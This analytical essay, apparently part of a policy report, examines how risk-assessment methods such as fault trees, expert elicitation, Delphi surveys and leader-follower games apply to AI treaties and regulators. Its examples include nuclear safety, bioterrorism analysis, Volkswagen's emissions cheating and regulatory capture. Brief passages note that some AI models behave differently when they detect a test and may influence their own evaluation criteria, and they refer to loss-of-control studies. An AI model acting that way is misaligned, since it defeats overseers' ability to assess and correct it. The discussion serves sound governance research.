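A treaty can also fail while every member obeys it. Under the draft, the technical body may exempt activities that its director considers safe, including runs above the limit. It might first exempt a model for reading medical scans, then one for general medical research, and later a general-purpose model that hospitals say they need. If no council member objects, each run is authorised, so the fault tree's top event never occurs.

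The definition of forbidden research could shift in the same way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on Scher and colleagues' draft, leaves open where the boundaries should lie. Officials would have to set these boundaries and could later move them under pressure from companies or governments.

Governments sometimes reinterpret a treaty on a particular day. In 1985, for example, the Reagan administration announced a broader reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that would have allowed it to test space-based defences. An analyst could include such an announcement as an event in a fault tree, but a long series of small exemptions is harder to include because it has no obvious moment of failure.

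Doing nothing can also weaken the treaty, because a fixed compute limit allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the research limits failed to slow this trend, the director could lower the compute limit immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it. One member could therefore restore the old limit by withholding its consent.

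Event trees and dynamic gates do not solve this problem, because they are also built from events. The analyst could instead change the top event to "somebody completes a run that the treaty would have banned on the day it took effect". That would expose the growing exemptions, though it would also count harmless ones as failures. It would still miss a model that became dangerous through better algorithms while staying below the original limit. To cover that case, the top event would have to refer to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on abilities, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

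## Can probabilities be assigned to institutional failures?

To calculate the chance that an AI treaty fails, an analyst would need a probability for every basic event in its fault tree, including a member withdrawing. A fault tree for a licensing office would need the probability that the regulator does not act on a warning. Engineers estimate how often a relief valve seizes by counting failures among thousands of similar valves. There are too few similar regulators to do this, so the analyst has to rely on a short historical record, ask experts or forecasters, or accept a range of probabilities.

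### Counting past cases

A historical frequency is the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. Both numbers depend on which past cases the analyst considers similar enough to count, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. Suppose the analyst wants the chance that the United States or China leaves an AI treaty within ten years. Arms control offers several records, counted roughly here (a state-year is one state's membership for one year):

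| Past cases | Record | Implied chance that one of two members leaves within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 withdrawal in about 8,500 state-years | About 0.2% |
| Landmine ban treaty, to the end of 2024 | None in about 3,800 state-years | 0% |
| Landmine ban treaty, to the end of 2025 | 5 notices of withdrawal in about 4,000 state-years | About 2.5% |
| Five US–Russian treaties on nuclear weapons and missile defence | 2 withdrawals in about 99 treaty-years | About 18% |

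Excluding the zero, the highest estimate is more than fifty times the lowest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides the most data, but most of its members never had a serious nuclear weapons programme to give up. The US–Russian treaties are closer to the case in question because they bound two rival powers, but there are only five of them and the United States made both withdrawals. The analyst must also decide what counts as a withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 without leaving the treaty, and counting that as a withdrawal raises the last figure from 18 to 26 per cent.

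A treaty's record can quickly become out of date. No state had left the landmine treaty in a quarter of a century when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025. All five border Russia, which had invaded Ukraine three years earlier. Their decisions had largely the same cause, so counting them as five separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

Regulatory inaction is harder to count because most known cases ended badly. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 concern real dangers. It acts on 40 of those, misses the other 10, and correctly dismisses the 950 false alarms. The fault tree needs the share of real dangers that the regulator missed, which is 20 per cent. If each missed danger causes an accident, inquiries into those accidents will always find an ignored warning, which suggests a failure rate of 100 per cent. A count of all warnings would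 show no action on 96 per cent of them. Calculating the 20 per cent figure requires knowing which warnings were real, including those where early action prevented an accident.

Walkerton and Vioxx are therefore good evidence of how regulators fail but poor evidence of how often they do. Records of AI incidents have similar problems. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper on risk modelling draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describe concerns about selective reporting and about damage estimates that vary widely between sources.

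### Asking experts

When records are sparse, analysts can ask experts to estimate probabilities. In structured elicitation, a facilitator defines the event, collects each expert's estimate separately, and often lets the experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasons. Some facilitators also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to the estimates of those who do well.

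The Delphi method is a form of elicitation in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

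One of the 24 risks was governance failure, which the study defined as rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI. The 155 experts who claimed expertise in it put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at about 14 per cent if governments and companies carry on as they are. The figure for competition between developers or states was about 17 per cent.

The 14 per cent comes from experts' estimates of how severe the harm would be, not of how likely any regulator was to ignore a warning. An analyst could easily make the mistake of copying it into a fault tree as the chance that a regulator fails. An expert who thinks governance is certain to fail, with a 14 per cent chance that catastrophe follows, gives the same answer as one who thinks failure has a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 28 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe.

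The risks also overlap, so adding up the 24 figures would count some catastrophes more than once. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 per cent because it leads directly to other harms on the list, such as racing between developers. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, and they describe the results as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The experts may have been unusually worried, since some nominated themselves and all rated the risks they worked on. The scale also left a gap between "severe" financial losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion. One participant asked where to put the losses in between.

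A question for a fault tree would have to be narrower, specifying the warning, the action and the deadline. One example is "If the AI Office receives test results showing that a model on the European market can escape its developer's control, what is the chance that the Commission requests a restriction within 60 days?" Experts could still disagree widely, because the Commission has hardly any record of such decisions. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate them.

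Elicitation is also slow and expensive, and few people understand both AI and the institution in question. Some researchers therefore use language models in place of human experts. Jackson and colleagues describe early results as promising but point out the circularity of using AI models to estimate the dangers of AI models. The models' training data also probably contains far more about regulators that ignored warnings than about those that quietly acted on them, so their estimates may reproduce the bias of the accident inquiries.

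### Forecasts that can be scored

Unlike most experts, forecasters have a track record, because their probabilities can later be compared with what happened. According to Saeri and colleagues, research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the most accurate general forecasters do. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether those forecasters would do as well on technical questions about AI.

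Scoring works less well for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 treaties a 1 per cent chance of collapsing next year, and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. Assuming collapses are independent, the probability that no treaty collapses is 37 per cent if the first forecaster is right and 90 per cent if the second is. A year without a collapse is therefore weak evidence about which forecaster was right, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

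Forecasting is more useful for frequent, near-term events, such as a parliament approving a regulator's budget or developers meeting a reporting deadline. These are rarely the top event, but they can be basic events lower in the fault tree. A forecaster can build a record on them within a few years, though that record may stop being useful once developers learn how the regulator reacts.

### Ranges instead of single figures

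Analysts may be able to defend a range of probabilities when they cannot defend a single number. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes broad bands for both likelihood and severity, each covering perhaps an order of magnitude. For example, an assessor would put the likelihood of an event at between 1 and 10 per cent, and record the evidence and assumptions behind that choice.

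Such ranges widen quickly in a fault tree. If three independent events each have a chance of between 1 and 10 per cent, the chance of all three lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range may be too wide to decide a policy, but a single figure from the middle would hide how little the analyst knows.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. After *n* independent trials without the event, the upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. By the end of 2024, the landmine treaty had gone about 3,800 state-years without a withdrawal, which gives an upper limit of about one in 1,270 per state per year. For a treaty with about 165 members, that is at most about one withdrawal every eight years. There were five in 2025. The estimate assumed that conditions would stay the same and that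 states would decide independently.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models may give lower bounds on risk, since no model covers every way AI could cause harm. A lower bound can be enough to justify action, because the real risk is at least that high, but a claim of safety needs an upper bound.

### Safeguards that fail together

Even accurate figures for each safeguard can produce a badly wrong combined probability. Suppose a developer's internal review, an outside audit and a regulator's inspection each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

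Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that disables all three at once. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.01. The calculation becomes:

P = q + (1 − q) × r³

Here *q* is the chance of the shared cause, 0.01, and *r* is the chance that a safeguard fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. For each safeguard to still fail one time in ten overall, *r* must be 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.091. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 0.0107. This is roughly once in 93 cases, more than ten times as often as before, although each safeguard is individually as reliable as it was.

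The shared cause accounts for 0.01 of that 0.0107, so eliminating every other cause of failure would hardly change the total. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, similarly argues that when two barriers rarely fail separately, even an unlikely common cause can account for most of the probability that both fail.

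The error from assuming independence grows with the number of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of several AI safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If ten such techniques failed independently, the chance of all ten failing together would be one in ten billion. If a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten, the chance would be about one in a hundred, a hundred million times higher. The paper then questions whether such techniques fail independently.

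Having separate teams does not guarantee that their failures will be independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. It also cites a recent repeat of the experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in failures. Auditors and government inspectors who learned to test models at the same few companies could share blind spots for the same reason.

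Governance safeguards can also share something more tangible:

| What they share | How they fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | One budget cut leaves evaluators, inspectors and the staff who read whistleblowers' reports short of people | Pay for one group from a separate, protected source |
| Political will | A government that wants a company to succeed goes easy on its licence, its inspections and its fines | Give one of these powers to a court or to another country's regulator |
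| One contractor | Several developers rely on the same faulty test environment, as in the incidents at Irregular | Have each developer check the environment itself |
| The same information | The auditor, the regulator and its scientific advisers all read the developer's own test results | Have one of them run its own tests |

Shared information is the easiest common cause of failure to overlook. Three bodies with different staff, budgets and legal powers can all make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading report, even though they look independent on an organisation chart.

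Failures can also follow one another. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes software for building fault trees, distinguishes these cascading failures from simultaneous ones. A burst engine, for example, can damage several parts of an aircraft at once. In a cascading failure of AI governance, a developer might report an incident so late that the regulator has no time to test the model and accepts the developer's explanation. Safety standards often require engineers to look for both kinds of failure.

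*Defense in Depth* (2019) adjusts the calculation with a dependence factor, which is above one if defences tend to fail together. Nobody has measured this factor for regulators, but an analyst can approach it by asking experts, "If the audit and the developer's review have both missed a danger, how often would the inspection miss it too?" Experts may have a sensible view on this even if they have never heard of a dependence factor. If the defences fail independently, the answer is still 10 per cent. In the example with the shared cause, it is 59 per cent, because two failures make it likely that the shared cause is present.

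If the analyst knows nothing about how the safeguards' failures depend on each other, the probability that all three fail together could be anywhere from zero to one in ten. It is one in ten if they always fail at the same time. Assuming independence gives one in 1,000, which is near the bottom of that range.

### A disputed total for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced these problems in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites.

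For some combinations of failures, the study's analysts calculated the probability if the failures were independent and the probability if they always occurred together, then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product). For the three safeguards above, this gives √(0.001 × 0.1), or 0.01, which happens to be close to the answer with a shared cause. But the method would give 0.01 for any three safeguards that each fail one time in ten, whether they shared a budget or had nothing in common.

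While the study was under way, an accident showed the importance of shared causes. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems, including its emergency cooling, because their cables ran through the same space.

In 1978 a review group appointed by the Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group criticised the treatment of common-cause failures and said that the summary described the study poorly. It also judged the basic method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more, for example to decide which safety problems deserved attention. In January 1979 the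 Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. A minor fault grew worse because a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, on which regulators had concentrated. Its ranking of causes therefore proved useful, even though the Commission had disowned its estimate of the total risk.

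Later experience has not shown whether the total was right either. The study covered commercial reactors cooled by ordinary water. American reactors of this type have operated for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one partial meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If the true rate were one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22 per cent chance of at least one in that time. If the rate were ten times higher, there would be a 29 per cent chance of at most one. The record is consistent with both rates, and operators have changed their reactors and training since 1979, so the early record may be a poor guide to present risk. AI regulators would have far less experience to go on.

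### The argument over numbers for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues argue for adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the tradition of the Reactor Safety Study, to AI. They accept that its usual tools fit AI badly. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, cables and transformers, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. But they argue that companies and governments already make judgements about risk, often with hidden assumptions, and that auditors can examine an estimate if it is written down with its reasons.

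There is a strong argument for stating numbers even when they are uncertain, because critics can then examine the assumptions behind them. A critic can only disagree with an official who calls the risk of a regime failing "low". If the official says "one in 1,000, from three safeguards that each fail one time in ten", the critic can ask why the calculation treats the safeguards as independent. But this helps only if the official publishes the working and readers look at it. The Reactor Safety Study's comparison of reactor accidents with meteorite strikes reached the public more than its margins of error did.

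Modelling is most advanced for cyber attacks. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, and elsewhere have divided attacks into steps using a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Jackson and colleagues explain that the models estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, the chance of success at each step, and the resulting harm. Human experts and language models translate scores on two hacking tests into these estimates, and a computer runs many combinations of them to estimate a range for yearly damage.

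A simplified version shows the strength and weakness of this approach:

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

If AI raises each of the four factors by half, damage rises about fivefold, which is hard to see by looking at the factors one at a time. But if the analyst's estimate of each factor is twice the true value, the estimated damage is 16 times too high.

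Carlucci and colleagues studied how a developer could lose control of AI agents that write its code. They chose not to estimate likelihood or severity because figures based only on public information "would give a false impression of quantitative grounding". They argued that attempts to quantify loss of control fail at every stage, because no accepted catalogue breaks it down into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are too immature to supply the inputs. They did not rank their hazards either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how safeguards might fail but likewise does not estimate a probability of extinction.

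The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI worked on the cyber models and also co-wrote the study that deliberately omits likelihoods. There are decades of evidence about how attackers break into computers, but no comparable evidence about companies losing control of AI agents. Carlucci and colleagues also expect that a developer could set priorities using its own records of incidents, monitoring and code review. They object to numbers without data, and a regulator could meet part of that objection by requiring developers to collect the data.

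Institutional failures fall between these two cases. Regulators keep records of how long they take to answer a report and how many inspections they cancel, so an analyst could estimate both reasonably well. How a government would respond to a dangerous model from its country's most valuable company is closer to loss of control, because there may be no precedent.

Jackson and colleagues identify two problems that neither side has solved, dependence between inputs and validation. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". The number of possible pairwise links grows quickly, from 10 among five inputs to 45 among ten. Validation is difficult because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare with a model, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods. Analysts can still check whether small changes in the inputs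 overturn the result, but a model that passes this test can still be wrong.

### Comparing designs and declaring a regime safe

How much these problems matter depends on the decision. Return to the three safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and suppose a government can afford one improvement. It can add a fourth safeguard, equally reliable but exposed to the same shared cause, or it can free one of the existing three from that cause, for instance by giving the inspectors their own source of evidence. The table gives the chance that every safeguard fails:

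| Share of each safeguard's failures due to the shared cause | Three safeguards, as now | With a fourth that shares the cause | With one of the three freed from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 10% | 0.0107 | 0.0101 | 0.0018 |
| 50% | 0.0501 | 0.0500 | 0.0053 |

Nobody knows which row describes a real regime. But freeing one safeguard from the shared cause is the better choice once that cause accounts for more than about 1 per cent of failures, and at 10 per cent it is better by a factor of more than five. A government that believes its safeguards have anything substantial in common can therefore choose between the two designs without knowing the exact percentage. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that disagree on total damage but rank the remedies in the same order.

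Suppose the law instead calls the regime safe if all its safeguards fail together in fewer than one in 200 cases (0.005). The existing design passes easily in the first two rows and fails in the last two. The result depends on a share that nobody has measured, so a developer or ministry that wants a particular answer can choose the row that gives it.

Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which regulators compare developers' audited estimates with a fixed limit, which would require this second kind of judgement. They want the models to account for dependence, which would help, but an auditor who also lacks data can only replace one assumption with another. Saeri and colleagues likewise apply a limit to their experts' answers, writing that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Elsewhere they caution that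 10 per cent is only a reference level and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The answers are good evidence that many specialists are alarmed, but they cannot establish whether a regime meets a numerical limit.

Some requirements need no probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Nuclear regulators, for example, require a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails, however reliable that component is. Touzet and colleagues think such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models. Institutions, however, are easier to inspect because their powers, budgets and contracts are mostly in writing. A legislature could require that no single vote, budget line or contractor be able to disable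 every safeguard, and an auditor could check this from the documents without estimating any failure rates.

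## Why do the methods break down when the regulated parties respond?

Better records would make it easier to estimate how likely some institutional failures are, but they don't reliably predict the behavior of a strategic actor, which observes the safeguards and chooses its conduct in response.

### An evader who knows the odds

Suppose a developer wants to hide a large training run and can use either of two evasions from the licensing worksheet. It can divide the run between affiliated companies, which inspectors detect 90 per cent of the time, or train abroad, which they detect 50 per cent of the time. In the past, 90 per cent of evaders divided the run. If future evaders behave the same way, the share that escapes is

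0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

Divided runs account for 9 of those 14 percentage points. An analyst who treats evasion as a fixed frequency would therefore advise the regulator to watch divided runs more closely.

A developer that knows the detection rates will train abroad and escape half the time. Following the analyst's advice makes this worse. Suppose that moving inspectors raises detection of one evasion by as many points as it lowers detection of the other:

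| Detection of divided runs | Detection of runs abroad | Escapes if evaders repeat past habits | Escapes if evaders know the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 6% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% | 14% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

The regulator does best against informed evaders by splitting inspections so that each kind of evasion is equally likely to be detected, because under any other split they choose the kind less likely to be caught. But if evaders are assumed to keep their past habits, this split looks more than twice as bad as the existing one, so an official who proposed it would have to argue against the office's own statistics.

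Those statistics may also misdescribe the past if they cover only the evaders whom inspectors caught. Suppose 500 developers divided their runs and 100 trained abroad, and inspectors caught 450 of those who divided their runs and 50 of those who trained abroad. Divided runs would make up 90 per cent of the known cases and training abroad 10 per cent. But one in six of all the evaders trained abroad, and the true escape rate was about 17 per cent.

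### The dispute over bioterrorism

Security analysts in the United States argued over this problem for several years. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first assessment of bioterrorism risk, which ranked 28 biological agents. Its main tool was an event tree that ran from a terrorist group's decision to attack to the consequences. Experts supplied a probability for each of the terrorists' choices, such as the target and the pathogen, much as they would for the failure of a reactor (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*).

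A National Research Council committee reviewed the method for DHS and objected in its 2008 report that the analysis should calculate the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action rather than take it as an input. The model's probabilities described past events, whereas terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to any weakness they see. The committee added that the model treated the defenders' own choices as random too (chapter 7). The model also allowed for a series of attacks, although the committee believed that every assumption in it would change after the first one. The committee advised DHS to correct the faults, which also included mathematical errors and needless complexity, before basing decisions on the assessment.

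Parnell and his co-authors, who all sat on the committee, use the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aircraft. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. Any single detailed plot is improbable beforehand, but an event tree can add up the risk from many plots, so the example is less damaging to the method than it seems. A more serious mistake would be to keep the same probabilities after new defences changed which targets were easy to attack.

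DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism in a response to the committee's draft. It argued that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities, so the estimates already reflected an intelligent opponent. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. A simpler analysis that DHS ran in parallel confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. DHS also objected that the committee's alternative models assumed terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, when even the government's own models could not always predict this. A realistic model would need data on how much damage terrorists expect, which nobody had.

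With its response, DHS enclosed a survey of expert opinion and literature by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. DHS took it as evidence that specialists were divided. In 2010 Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues defended the use of probabilistic risk analysis for terrorism in the journal *Risk Analysis*, including this formula:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success × consequences

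They saw no fundamental difference between estimating these probabilities from current knowledge and doing the same for natural hazards or engineered systems.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already objected, among other things, that the formula omits correlations between its terms, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack on a port would succeed 60 per cent of the time, and an attack on a warehouse at a random moment would succeed 50 per cent of the time because its guard is asleep half the time. If everything else is equal, the formula ranks the port as the greater risk. But an attacker who watches the warehouse and strikes when the guard is asleep will succeed every time, which makes the warehouse the greater risk.

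*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how an attacker's research can change the best defence. In its example, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the better plan will protect against B, which saves 540,000 lives on average.

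Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and tries A if it won't. B has a 60 per cent chance of working. Protecting against B still saves 540,000 lives, but partial protection against both saves 576,000. The difference is only about 7 per cent, so the example establishes the principle but doesn't show that the error is usually large.

Their most striking example concerns historical records. The figures are hypothetical:

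| | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier for both groups, and its overall success rate is low only because elite attackers rarely tried it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushes attackers from A to B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles. A regulator who compares loopholes by their past success rates could make the same mistake if well-advised companies favoured one loophole and badly advised companies another.

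Ezell replied that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts obviously take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Ezell had also pointed to a military system for forecasting crises, whose standards were 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the system that found a naive model could come close to these figures largely by assuming that current conditions would continue. Such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict.

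They overreach when they cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book as evidence that expert predictions about foreign leaders and combatants are slightly less useful than random guesses. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some people predicted political events much better than chance. Neither side was neutral, since Brown had served on the Council's committee and Ezell had advised DHS on its response.

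Clarifying the purpose of the estimate resolves much of the disagreement. An analyst who understands a group's aims may be able to make a sensible estimate of what it would attack given today's defences. But DHS wanted the assessment to guide spending on defences, and new defences change the conditions the estimate depends on. The critics are right about that use, even if the original estimates were good.

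DHS kept the assessment. The National Academies' later *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequences as a suitable framework, but called risk a function of the three, which allows for correlations that a simple product omits. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later reported that DHS was still using research to improve the assessment and had updated its data on eight biological agents since 2010.

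### Putting the evader's choice into the model

In a leader-follower game, which economists also call a Stackelberg game, one party commits to a plan and the other observes it before choosing. For each way of dividing the inspectors, the analyst works out which evasion would suit the developer best, then recommends the division under which that evasion benefits the developer least. In the example above, this method leads to equal detection. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox recommending such models as practical alternatives to the product formula.

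The Research Council's committee proposed a three-stage version, in which the defender invests, the attacker responds, and the defender then uses those investments to limit the damage. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) develops a similar model for managing bioterrorism risk. From 2007, police at Los Angeles airport used a leader-follower game to randomise their road checkpoints and dog patrols.

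These models require the analyst to know what the other party wants, but companies have little reason to tell a regulator what a loophole is worth to them. Suppose that training abroad is worth twice as much to the developer as dividing the run, perhaps because electricity is cheaper there. The regulator should then detect 60 per cent of divided runs and 80 per cent of runs abroad, because the developer's expected gain is the same either way (0.4 × 1 = 0.2 × 2). A regulator who did not know about the electricity would stay at 70 per cent for both, and going abroad would raise the developer's expected gain by half, from 0.4 to 0.6.

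Adversarial risk analysis does not assume that the opponent is well informed. David Banks, a member of the Research Council's committee, set out the method with David Ríos Insua and Jesús Ríos in 2009, a year after the committee's report. The analyst models the decision as the opponent might see it and assigns probabilities to what the opponent might want and believe. A computer draws from those probabilities, finds the choice that would look best to that opponent, and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a particular choice is the estimated probability that the opponent will make it. The opponent's choice is therefore an output of the analysis, as the committee wanted, and the method allows for opponents who misjudge the consequences, as DHS wanted.

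A simple version shows when equal detection is worthwhile. Let *s* be the share of evaders who know the odds, while the rest repeat past habits. The share that escapes under the existing arrangement is

0.14 + 0.36 × *s*

With equal detection, 30 per cent of evaders escape, regardless of *s*, the share who know the odds. The existing arrangement gives the same result when *s* is about 44 per cent. If 60 per cent of evaders know the odds, about 36 per cent escape under the existing arrangement, so equal detection is better. If 20 per cent know them, about 21 per cent escape, and the regulator should leave the inspectors where they are or even move more of them to divided runs.

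However, someone still has to estimate *s*, so the analysis again depends on expert judgement, now about what evaders know rather than what they will do. A sophisticated developer may also be modelling the regulator, in which case the analyst has to guess what the developer guesses about the regulator, and so on, with no good rule for where to stop.

To avoid the estimate, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists all the probabilities consistent with what he or she knows and chooses the plan whose worst result is least bad. If *s* could be anything, this gives equal detection. If nobody turns out to know the odds, 16 more evaders per hundred escape under that plan.

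### When the regulated party controls the test

So far the regulator has known how well its inspections work, but a company can undermine that knowledge, as Volkswagen did. It sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency found that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

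The laboratory's instruments were accurate. An FMEA of the testing system would have listed failures such as a badly calibrated sensor or a careless technician. Repeating the test would have given the same wrong answer and made regulators more confident in it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year, and admitted to the software in September 2015 after they threatened not to approve its next models.

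The company also responded to the investigation in a way that no one could have predicted from a failure rate. It admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that it had told regulators and customers that a 2014 software update would improve the cars. The update actually helped the software recognise tests more reliably.

Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test. A related danger, one of the eight hazards Carlucci and colleagues list, is that an AI system influences the criteria people use to evaluate it.

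Regulators usually address this by measuring under conditions that the regulated party cannot recognise, or by using evidence it does not produce. The EU added emissions tests on public roads in 2017. Traffic, hills and weather make these tests less repeatable, so legislators at first allowed new cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI regulator could test models on tasks that resemble ordinary use, but results would vary more and developers could dispute them more easily. Realistic tests also bring a model closer to real systems that it could damage, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

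### A regulator that does not want to act

In a fault tree, "the regulator fails to act" is usually a basic event with a single probability. This is misleading if the regulator treats some companies differently. Suppose it receives 100 valid warnings, 90 about small firms and 10 about the country's leading developer. If it acts on every warning about the small firms and none about the leading developer, its overall failure rate is 10 per cent, but the rate is 100 per cent for the company most likely to build a dangerous model.

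Economists call this regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. This can happen without bribery, since officials may depend on a company for information, hope to work there, or come to share its view of what is reasonable. In 2020 a US House committee reporting on the Boeing 737 MAX described cases in which managers at the Federal Aviation Administration sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including one about the protection of the aircraft's rudder cable.

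Sometimes the pressure on a regulator comes from the government above it. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission of the Japanese parliament later blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. An STPA control structure would show the ministry directing the agency, but analysts using STPA normally assume that a higher controller is trying to keep the system safe. In AI governance, if a minister wants a developer to succeed, better feedback may only lead the minister to tell the regulator sooner to leave the developer alone.

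One repair is to include the regulator as a player in the game. Jean Tirole's 1986 model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, which correspond here to the government, the regulator and the developer. The agent can pay the supervisor to hide bad news, and the principal can prevent this by making an honest report worth more to the supervisor than anything the agent would offer. That could be very expensive if a favourable report is worth $50 million to a developer, and the government would also have to match informal rewards such as a later job. The solution also doesn't work when the government itself prefers leniency, because it requires a principal who wants to hear the truth.

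In that case the check has to come from outside the chain of command. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1991 that public-interest groups receive the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to bring cases themselves. Companies could capture these groups too, although capturing both would be harder. The arrangement is also slower and gives more people access to model details that could help an attacker.

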